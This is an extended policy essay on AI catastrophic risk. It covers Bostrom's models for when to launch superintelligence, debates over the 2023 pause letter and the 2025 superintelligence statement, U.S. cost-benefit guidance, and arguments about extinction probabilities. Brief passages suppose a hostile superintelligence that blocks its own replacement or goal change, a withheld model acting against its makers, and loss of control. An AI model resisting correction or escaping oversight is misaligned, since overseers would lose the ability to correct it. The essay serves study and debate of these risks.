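Bostrom repeated his 2002 argument that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, and added that this could justify hurrying even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology. But the argument assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. He thought the risk would probably fall over several decades, because researchers had only just begun to study how to control such a machine. He also thought other causes were very unlikely to produce an existential disaster within a decade, so a ten-year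 delay would add very little state risk and might make the transition to superintelligence much safer.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, the risk of the step to superintelligence is the target risk, and the state risks are countervailing risks of delay. Bostrom's terms also separate side effects that grow with each year a precaution lasts from those that do not.

The weak point in Bostrom's argument is his estimate that state risks are low. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 guide for a reading group on his book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations among some 10^22 stars, so some step between a young planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably destroys civilisations like ours. A runaway AI is unlikely to be the cause, because it would spread through space as visibly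 as its makers, so other dangers may be larger than Bostrom supposed. This objection loses its force if the hard step is in the past, such as the origin of life.

### What a year of waiting costs

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turned the comparison into a calculation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The best moment to launch it comes when another year of safety research would improve the odds of success by no more than other disasters would reduce them. If the launch risk p shrinks at a steady yearly rate r, and other disasters have a yearly chance m, that moment comes when

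p = m / (m + r)

Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that it would be rational for people who cared mainly about their own survival to accept much larger risks.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the case that worried Binder, counting only the interests of people now alive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that without it everyone will still die, of age and disease. He thinks building it is more like having a dangerous heart operation than playing Russian roulette.

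Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

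Few people would launch at once with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, because they could wait for the odds to improve. Bostrom therefore also considers when to launch. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of the people who would benefit die in each year of waiting. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, his formula favours waiting until the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. At that point, another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but deaths during that year would roughly cancel out the gain.

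The 2.5 per cent annual death rate is too high for decisions about the next few years. Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. The higher rate comes from assuming that everyone faces the same chance of death each year, but most people die old. The next table applies his formula with both rates and adds a third case, in which only extinction counts and the chance of it from other causes is 1 in 1,000 each year. In all three, the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

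| What waiting costs each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.8% of people die (current deaths) | 6% | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |

The 11 years would shrink somewhat because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The wait grows if people value distant years less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's eight months becomes about two and a half years. He also accounts for few people being willing to stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left, which lengthens the wait further.

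Judging by the table, Bostrom's apparent change of mind since 2014 is mostly a change in whose interests he counts. He already wrote in the book that people who care only about the living should prefer speed. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing*, he says he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside. He warns in the paper that the calculations alone do not support any particular policy.

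Readers still took it as a recommendation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, also read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

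The paper's bibliography includes nothing by Graham, Posner, Sunstein or Wiener, but Bostrom clearly rederives some of their arguments. His main point, that the choice is between two risky courses, is the central claim of *Risk vs. Risk*, and his comparison with surgery is close to Wiener's comparison of regulators with doctors.

### The pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had put Posner and Sunstein on a reading list eight years earlier, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, asked all laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again.

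In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to the letter. Some critics expected the letter to achieve nothing and others expected it to do harm. One reader of the article complained that Mowshowitz had ignored the danger that China, or anyone else beyond the reach of the American government, would gain an insurmountable lead.

The racing objection applies to a pause that only some developers observe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, treat the race itself as a source of catastrophe, because competition may push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. In their view, a pause that covered everyone would reduce the danger that a partial pause might increase. Much of the argument about racing is therefore about whether anyone could get all the important developers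 to stop.

Critics also warned of a hardware overhang. If companies stop training large models while chips keep getting faster and cheaper, the first developer to resume could suddenly jump far ahead, leaving less time to notice problems and respond. Bostrom had given most of the reasoning in 2014, when he argued that rapid progress in computer hardware was probably bad. As *Superintelligence 27* summarises it, plentiful hardware lets people build powerful machines that they understand less well, makes the final leap more sudden and helps small, careless projects catch up.

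Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would also slow safety research, because researchers learn how to make AI safe by working with the newest systems. One commenter replied that she had argued against a temporary measure by a few countries, while many supporters wanted a stopgap to give governments time to agree on international rules.

Supporters can answer the overhang objection by widening the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to cover computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms as well as advanced AI itself. This removes most of the overhang but requires far more enforcement, which brings its own dangers. Yudkowsky accepted those dangers in a March 2023 article for *Time*, writing that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to run some risk of nuclear war, to prevent large training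 runs. That is a risk trade-off in Graham and Wiener's sense, but he did not estimate how much nuclear risk the policy would add. His ranking makes sense if he is right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who put that probability at 5 per cent would need an estimate of the added nuclear risk to judge the policy.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no pause followed, so the objections remain untested predictions. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months after the letter that he had not expected the companies to stop, and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

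Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret programmes. A national-security exemption might shift work towards weapons. A pause that came too early might discredit a later, more useful one, and a short pause might become a permanent ban. He also lists two possible good side effects, more money for safety research and better general preparation for AGI.

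Rascoff and Revesz's criticism of analysts who look mainly for harms applies to Bostrom's list, which leaves out, for example, the extra time a pause would give workers and lawmakers to adapt to existing systems.

### Who has to prove what

In January 2017 the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. One was that efforts to deal with AI risks, especially catastrophic ones, must be "commensurate with their expected impact". This is close to the mildest form of Sunstein's catastrophe principle, under which regulators only have to follow expected value.

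For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that very large numbers of victims could "break" an expected-value calculation even when the probability was tiny, the problem Yudkowsky had called Pascal's mugging. Soares objected instead that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, so a smaller risk that people can reduce may deserve more attention than a larger one they cannot. Parson had made this argument against Posner's totals ten years earlier. Nobody in Conn's article mentions Posner, Sunstein or Wiener.

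The pause letter contained a stricter rule, that powerful AI systems should be developed only once people are confident that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread Statement had done for threats to health and the environment.

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

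This is a strong precautionary rule. It is clearer than the Wingspread Statement, which did not specify how much proof the proponent of an activity needs. It is also stricter than the rule for medicines that Sachs used as his model, because developers would have to satisfy most of a scientific field and then the public, rather than a regulator.

Two signatories described the statement differently. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell as denying that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a request for adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Both descriptions are accurate, because a requirement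 to prove safety is a ban until someone can meet it, and people disagree about how long that would take.

Sunstein's objection is especially strong here because a prohibition would also postpone benefits. If Bostrom is right about medicine, patients would die waiting, as they do during long drug trials. The institute answers that the statement leaves room for specialised AI tools in health, energy and education, which could deliver many of the benefits, though nobody knows how many. Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready. If so, the prohibition may forbid some of the work needed to produce the evidence for lifting it.

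The demand for public support has no equivalent in Sunstein's principles, which leave officials to weigh the risks and benefits. In an American poll that the institute commissioned, 64 per cent thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. This counts against Wiener's claim that the public neglects dangers nobody has experienced, at least for a danger that films and newspapers have made vivid. But the respondents lost nothing by choosing caution, and they did not have to say what they would give up for it.

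### An agreement without a shared theory

The 2025 signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, along with Nobel laureates and religious leaders. They are unlikely to agree on why superintelligence would be bad. Some fear extinction, others unemployment, the loss of liberty or an offence to human dignity.

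Sunstein had described agreements of this kind in 1995, in work on constitutional law unrelated to catastrophe. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people settle on a practice or a ruling while disagreeing about the principle behind it, so judges with incompatible philosophies can still decide a case together. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (one of the three writers on "boring apocalypses") brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with those concerned about distant and extreme ones by agreeing on policies that both favoured for their own reasons.

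Stix and Maas cite Sunstein and use his idea for its original purpose, so they engage fully with his work, though not with his work on risk. The 2025 statement shows a limit of the idea, because signatories who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about what would prove safety. Someone worried about extinction might accept a machine that reliably obeys its owners, but someone worried about tyranny would want to know who the owners are.

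### The evidence dilemma

Few governments have considered a complete prohibition. Most have faced the narrower question of how much evidence to require before they regulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts under Bengio's chairmanship, called this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can change so quickly that a government has to weigh a risk before much research on it exists. Its measures may prove useless or unnecessary if it acts early, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

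Governments had faced the same dilemma in 1992, when Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration ruled out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It left open how much to spend on a danger of unknown size, which Posner's inverse method addresses. Suppose AI safety rules would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly risk of extinction. If extinction is valued at a loss of $600 trillion, as Posner proposed, the rules are worth their cost when that risk is above 1 in 30,000. A government that insists on strong evidence before acting is requiring a probability many thousands of times higher. It may still be right to wait if it doubts that the rules would halve the risk.

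In 2025, two groups of AI researchers disputed how much evidence AI regulation should require. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that a very high standard leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, and that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed 15 regulatory goals meant to produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors wanted scientific understanding to guide policy, but also wanted policy to generate evidence through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers.

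The two groups recommend much the same first steps and differ mainly over what a government should do about dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. The 1986 change to the American rule on worst cases raised the same issue. The rule began to require credible scientific evidence, which is scarce for any disaster that has not happened. Casper and his colleagues' objection to evidence-based policy is also a good objection to the 1986 rule. The usual reply, that an inquiry into worst cases has no logical end, applies to AI too. Most of this argument does not apply to rules that only gather information, because they impose little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

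### Paying to keep the choice open

Sunstein's condition for option value is that gathering information is worthwhile only if someone can still act on it. Bostrom expected in 2014 that a hostile superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals, so launching it would be as irreversible as flooding a valley, while a pause keeps the option of not launching.

But a decision not to launch can also become permanent. Bostrom compares the danger to that of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Officials who could approve a launch might likewise put it off each year, especially if they were neither old nor ill. A permanent pause would lose any benefits superintelligence could have brought, so this is one of Sunstein's cases with irreversible losses on both sides.

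The value of waiting then depends on how fast people learn. Bostrom assumes very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after AGI-level systems exist, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. If he is right, a short pause at that stage would improve safety far more than one in 2023 would have. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He supports this important assumption about the pace of progress only by argument.

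He also models safety tests, assuming that the launch risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50. A system's chance of failing a test equals its launch risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass lowers the average estimate from 50 per cent to about 20, and one failure raises it to about 80.

If the only choice were to launch now or never, and the decision-maker cared only about life expectancy, a test would be useless unless it could push the estimated risk of catastrophe above 97 per cent. Even after one failure, the gamble would look attractive. Bostrom's tests are valuable because a failure can lead people to wait and improve the system. He adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge would let the results change their decision.

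Toby Ord's "long reflection", a period of thought after humanity has made itself safe, applies option value on the largest scale, because nobody would do anything irreversible until it was over. Like Sunstein's regulators, humanity would not know the value of what it might destroy and would give something up to find out. If the reflection postponed technologies that would help people alive at the time, however, they would bear the loss. Someone who counts all future generations will find that loss trivial, but Bostrom's elderly patient will not.

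### A one-year pause, worked through

Suppose governments persuade the leading developers to stop training more powerful models for a year, to reduce the risk that people lose control of a future system and it kills everyone. Nobody has observed such an event, so the evidence for the risk is mostly expert judgment, theory and experiments on existing systems.

Graham and Wiener sorted side effects into four types, by whether the harm is the same kind as the original risk and whether it falls on the same people. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so only people not yet born can count as "different people". The two types that involve different people therefore matter little in a one-year AI pause.

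| Effect of the pause | What might happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk offset: same harm, same people | Other developers overtake, or progress jumps when training resumes | Argument, since nobody has tried it; in early 2026 Bostrom put the leader's advantage at a few months |
| Risk substitution: different harm, same people | People die of diseases that advanced AI would have cured | Good records of deaths; none of how many AI would prevent |
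| Risk transfer: same harm, different people | A pause of decades passes the danger to people born later | Follows from the length of the pause |
| Risk transformation: different harm, different people | The system of enforcement becomes a lasting tyranny | Argument and historical analogy |
| Ancillary benefits | Weapons knowledge spreads more slowly; society has time to adapt; safety research gets more money | Some on weapons, little on the rest |

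The evidence on weapons includes a 2022 experiment described by Hendrycks and colleagues. Researchers took an AI system designed to find harmless drugs, made it seek toxic molecules instead, and got 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours. This shows that AI can help with such work, but a pause on the largest general models would not have affected this specialised system.

Wiener's formula subtracts the increase in countervailing risks from the reduction in the target risk. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths. Suppose a pause in AI development cuts extinction risk from 10 per cent to 9, but creates a one in five chance that a careless rival takes the lead and adds three points. The expected offset is 0.6 of a point, or 48 million expected deaths, leaving an expected net gain of 32 million lives.

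The deaths caused by delaying medical advances must be subtracted from that figure. If superintelligence would soon have ended all deaths, a one-year delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths, and the pause would do more harm than good. If it would have prevented a quarter of them, the delay would lead to about 16 million, and the pause would be worthwhile even without its ancillary benefits. All these probabilities are invented, and modest changes to any of them would reverse the conclusion. Baum had the same difficulty in analysing the use of nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids.

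The exercise does show that better evidence would help most in estimating the chance that a rival overtakes. The answer is very sensitive to that chance, which is a guess, while deaths from disease are well recorded. The exercise also suggests risk-superior moves. Including more developers in the pause reduces the offset, and starting it when near-AGI systems are available for study may increase the safety gained per year. Both require preparation well before the pause begins.

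Generations have conflicting interests in a pause, which the totals don't show. Old and sick people are the most likely to die during the year of the pause and have the least to lose from an early launch, while young and healthy people gain the most from the added safety. Graham and Wiener wanted officials to notice when a precaution shifts danger from one group to another. A pause does this among people alive today, even though extinction would kill everyone.

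### Pausing alone and holding models back

Bostrom thinks the pause with the fewest side effects is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions. It needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Its benefit is also small, because a company three months ahead can pause for at most three months without falling behind.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

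The racing argument gives a company a reason to drop such a promise, since pausing alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But every competitor can make the same argument, and each can regard itself as the careful one. The argument also doesn't account for the value of committing in advance, before a company knows what its tests will find and while it has less to lose by agreeing to stop. Without a promise, the company has to decide whether to act on a bad result when it has the most to lose by stopping, and Bostrom's tests are of little use if nobody will act on the results.

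A company that does not want to stop training can instead withhold a finished model. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, because it keeps the model away from criminals and terrorists. It does much less against a model that acts against its makers' wishes, because the company would still be running it, possibly with wide access to the company's computers and research. Withholding may even make that danger worse, since outsiders who might have found a fault never see the model. It also leaves the most capable systems in the hands of a few companies, which is a different kind of harm to everyone else.

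## Lawyers and economists apply the older tools to AI, 2021–2026

Most people who argued about pausing AI did not cite the legal scholarship on risk. A smaller group, mostly lawyers and economists, applied Posner's and Sunstein's methods to AI. Several of them began with the instructions that American agencies follow when comparing a regulation's costs and benefits.

### Rewriting Circular A-4

In January 2021 President Biden asked the White House budget office to modernise the review of federal regulations and to consider the interests of future generations. This created an opportunity to revise Circular A-4, the 2003 guide to cost-benefit analysis. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for what is now the Institute for Law and AI, proposed amending the circular. It defines a catastrophic threat as one that could kill at least tens of millions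 of people. It considers extinction together with smaller catastrophes because policies that reduce one risk usually reduce the other.

Circular A-4 covers only formal rules, so Phillips-Robins drafted two more documents. The first, a set of non-binding principles, would encourage every agency to keep a register of catastrophic risks and not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. The second, an executive order, would require agencies to report each year on such risks, with experts' estimates and proposals for action. He hoped the reports would attract attention from Congress and the public.

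Phillips-Robins's amendment to the circular would have agencies apply numerical cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic risks, which he prefers to precaution. Supporters of precaution often rely on Knightian uncertainty, which he considers an incoherent idea for practical policy. He follows Milton Friedman's argument that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Someone invited to a restaurant during an epidemic has to go or stay at home, and either choice implies a view of the danger. An official's decision to do nothing about climate change also implies a view of the danger. Phillips-Robins grants that people estimate probabilities badly, but he thinks the same biases affect rules of thumb such as precaution, so the remedy is better estimates.

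He also thinks maximin leads to bad decisions. Suppose a new heart drug will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious danger to millions of users. Under maximin, regulators would reject the drug. But even if the hidden danger would kill five million people, the expected toll is only 50 deaths. For other threats, such as pandemics, maximin cannot rank the policies, much as Bostrom had argued about extinction in 2002, because every policy leaves some chance of the worst case. The author adds that an official who limits precaution to plausible threats needs probabilities anyway and might as well use them for a full analysis.

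These arguments work well against maximin as a general rule, but less well against Sunstein's narrower version, which weighs how bad the worst case is against the cost of eliminating it. Friedman's point also proves less than Phillips-Robins needs it to. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein observes that anyone could infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that dogs never face real uncertainty.

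Phillips-Robins did not trust the numbers alone either, partly because of the fat tails behind Weitzman's dismal theorem, which he illustrates with share prices. Between 1871 and 2021 the largest monthly rise in the main American index was 50.3 per cent, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would predict a largest rise of about 16 per cent.

His other reason was what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes dominate every decision. Almost everyone would prefer a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives to the certainty of saving one. Most would also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people. If each such step multiplies the chance of success by 0.99999, the chance falls to one in 100 after about 460,000 steps and keeps falling with further steps. Someone who accepts every step ends up preferring a tiny chance of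 saving an enormous number of people to a near-certain chance of saving a million. To avoid that conclusion, they have to say which step was wrong.

In practice, Phillips-Robins would distrust extreme estimates. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be credible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. He would therefore require agencies to add a convincing explanation in words whenever their numbers depend on a very small chance of a very large loss. This would exclude Pascal's mugger, but it might also exclude a real danger that is hard to explain, and two agencies could disagree about which explanations are convincing.

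The legal scholar Michael Livermore thought better methods would achieve little by themselves. In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), he pointed out that the White House regulatory office examines rules after an agency has proposed them. Nobody performs a cost-benefit analysis of a decision to do nothing, and he believed inaction was the more common cause of catastrophic risk. He wanted the office to search the whole government for worthwhile measures that agencies had neglected, including on AI. The closest precedents were Graham's prompt letters, which Wiener had praised in 2005, and a review of old regulations that Sunstein ran under President Obama. In December 2022 Congress passed a related law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks.

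### What the 2023 revision changed, and for how long

The budget office published a draft of the new Circular A-4 in April 2023. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a guide for the effective altruism community, highlights the draft's advice on break-even analysis. When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the draft suggested that an agency calculate "how much a regulatory alternative would need to reduce the probability" to justify its cost. This is close to Posner's inverse method, but it evaluates a single measure, as Parson had wanted, rather than total spending.

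The draft also recommended valuing all lives equally regardless of income, which would have met part of Waldron's complaint. A footnote encouraged analysts to consider whether a rule involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI 2023) welcomed the footnote but wanted more. Analysts had to cover every "important" and "likely" effect, and the institute asked the budget office to clarify that these words include catastrophes of very low probability. It also thought the draft needed more on how to value the option of avoiding an irreversible loss.

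One of the institute's suggestions would work against its own aim. It praised Britain's discount rate, which includes an allowance for the chance of a disaster that wipes out all the returns on a project. This allowance raises the rate, so distant benefits count for less. It accounts for the possibility that nobody will be alive to use a new railway, for example, but it does not count the benefit of a policy that makes this less likely.

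The budget office issued the final circular on 9 November 2023. No heading in The Regulatory Group's copy of *Circular No. A-4* (2023) mentions catastrophe. The change to the discount rates mattered most for distant disasters. According to a page on the American Economic Association's website, the new rates declined with time, from 2.0 per cent for effects before 2080 to 1.1 per cent for effects from 2164 to 2172. The 2003 circular had normally used 3 and 7 per cent, which the Institute for Policy Integrity criticised for greatly devaluing effects on future generations. A benefit worth $1 billion in 100 years is worth about $1 million today at 7 per cent, $52 million at 3 per cent and $138 million at 2 per cent.

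In January 2025 President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order that directed the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. Agencies had been using the 2023 version for proposed rules since March 2024 and for most final rules for only a month. The change restored the higher discount rates and removed the advice on catastrophes. The 2003 circular still recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot put a value on some effect, so analysts can still apply it to a catastrophe.

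The same order also requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, which may matter more. A rule against engineered germs could therefore have benefits far above its costs and still not go ahead, because the agency could not find ten others to remove.

Some critics of the 2023 version did not oppose revising the guide. In *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025), Viscusi, an economist best known for estimating the value of a statistical life, thought any centrist Democratic administration would probably have revoked the 2023 version too, but he agreed that the 2003 guide had needed another look.

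### What governments should pay to prevent a catastrophe

The closest successor to Posner's book is Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, first released in 2023, which cites him as a precedent. Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for spending more on prevention does not depend on the distant future. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, but count only American deaths in making their case.

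| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in the next 100 years (AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, nuclear war 5%, combined) | 17% |
| The same risk per decade | 1.85% |
| Assumed reduction over ten years from the measures they recommend | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American deaths avoided | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Present value, discounted at 7% for ten years | $646 billion |
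| Cost of the measures | less than $400 billion |

The three risk estimates come from Ord. The value of a life is the lowest in the Department of Transportation's range, and the discount rate is the highest that regulators used. The benefits are about 20 times the costs with the department's central figure of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3 per cent, and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic. They also calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive.

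By their method, a catastrophe that killed five-ninths of all Americans would be a loss of about $1.3 quadrillion, twice Posner's estimate of the cost of human extinction. The difference comes almost entirely from the value assigned to each life, which Posner had cut to $50,000.

Shulman and Thornley avoid Parson's objection because they price a set of measures and estimate what it would achieve. Their weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They may be right, but this thought experiment is not evidence. A slightly smaller reduction would be enough, since at their prices, spending $400 billion is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 0.06 points, or about 1 in 1,600.

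Combining the measures also hides large differences between them. A network to monitor rivers and sewage for new germs would cost about $122 billion over ten years, while AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate. Taken alone, the AI spending would need to reduce the risk by about 1 in 65,000 to justify its cost, which is a very small reduction if Ord's estimate is anywhere near right.

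The pandemic measures can also be justified without estimating the odds of an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad has come about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures are projected to cost. This argument is the strongest part of the paper, but it has no counterpart for AI.

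Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists, who care most about the distant future, to accept the same test in politics. They object to Matheny's approach, which counted all future people but judged the cost by the standards of ordinary health programmes. They argue that a government that funded everything that passed his test would impose costs most of its citizens would reject. They think longtermists should instead try to persuade the public to pay for extras, such as refuges where people could survive and rebuild.

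### Posner's inverse calculation for AI

Spending on AI safety can illustrate Posner's inverse method. One figure for that spending is the $20 million in research grants that the National Science Foundation announced in 2023. If that were a yearly budget, dividing it by Posner's $600 trillion cost of extinction would give an implied probability of 1 in 30 million a year. The $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley would allow for AI would give 1 in 600,000.

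Other estimates are much higher. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters and experts spent months debating such risks. Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), report the results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events) gave 0.38 per cent.

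Under Parson's correction, the right budget is a · P · L, where a measures how well spending works. The last two columns of the table give the value of a at which each budget would be right.

| Estimate of the risk | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | a if spending is $20 million | a if spending is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | $29 billion | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
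| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | $234 billion | 0.00009 | 0.004 |
| Ord, 10% in 100 years | 1 in 950 | $630 billion | 0.00003 | 0.002 |

A $20 million budget would be right only if safety research were almost useless. Even on the superforecasters' estimate, doubling the budget would have to cut the risk by less than one two-thousandth of its present size. At $1 billion, the case for spending more is weaker but still holds, unless doubling the budget would cut the risk by no more than about 2 per cent of its present size.

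The result depends on the choice of budget, an objection *Reason* made to Posner's plague calculation. Companies and charities also pay for safety research, and companies would do some of this research anyway to make a product that works. Unlike the danger from an asteroid, the danger from AI comes from an industry that governments can regulate. A rule that slows the industry costs the Treasury little, but the public may lose a great deal, and a full calculation would include that loss.

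The argument also fails for a firm sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million. That person's expected loss is under $8 million a year, so even $20 million is too much to spend. The argument therefore depends on whether there are grounds for rejecting such a low estimate.

### Can governments act on these estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has grounds for assigning a probability to extinction by AI, whether high or low. They consider three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. The second is to reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress or of losing control of a machine. The third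 is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a forecaster's track record would do little to show whether she exaggerates remote dangers. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She greatly exaggerates every remote danger, but this barely affects her score because remote dangers are a small part of her work and hardly ever happen. Telling the two apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the scoring rule most sensitive to her error, and about a trillion with another common rule.

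They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who find AI awe-inspiring are more likely to work on it, and the forecasting community overlaps with the movement that worries about extinction. The scoring rule also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score, while one who says 1 per cent and should have said zero loses almost nothing.

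Narayanan and Kapoor argue, partly on grounds of legitimacy, that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and a guess is not such a reason. They recommend policies that help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities at least lets people see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree about progress, since they favour forecasts of specific milestones.

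The essay is convincing about the numbers but less so about the policy. It also says that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented beneath the essay that this is a confident prediction about the same unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the danger, there is no basis for saying that restrictions increase it. Another reader also raised a problem for Wiener's formula. To measure how far a precaution reduces a risk, an analyst needs to know how large the risk would be without it. Companies always do some work to make their systems obey, because customers want that, so nobody can say what AI without precautions would look like.

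Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied that the law has dealt with this situation for a century. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, cites climate change, pandemics and genetic modification as dangers that governments have regulated without reliable probabilities. He argues that policymakers should follow maximin when a new technology carries a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate that risk.

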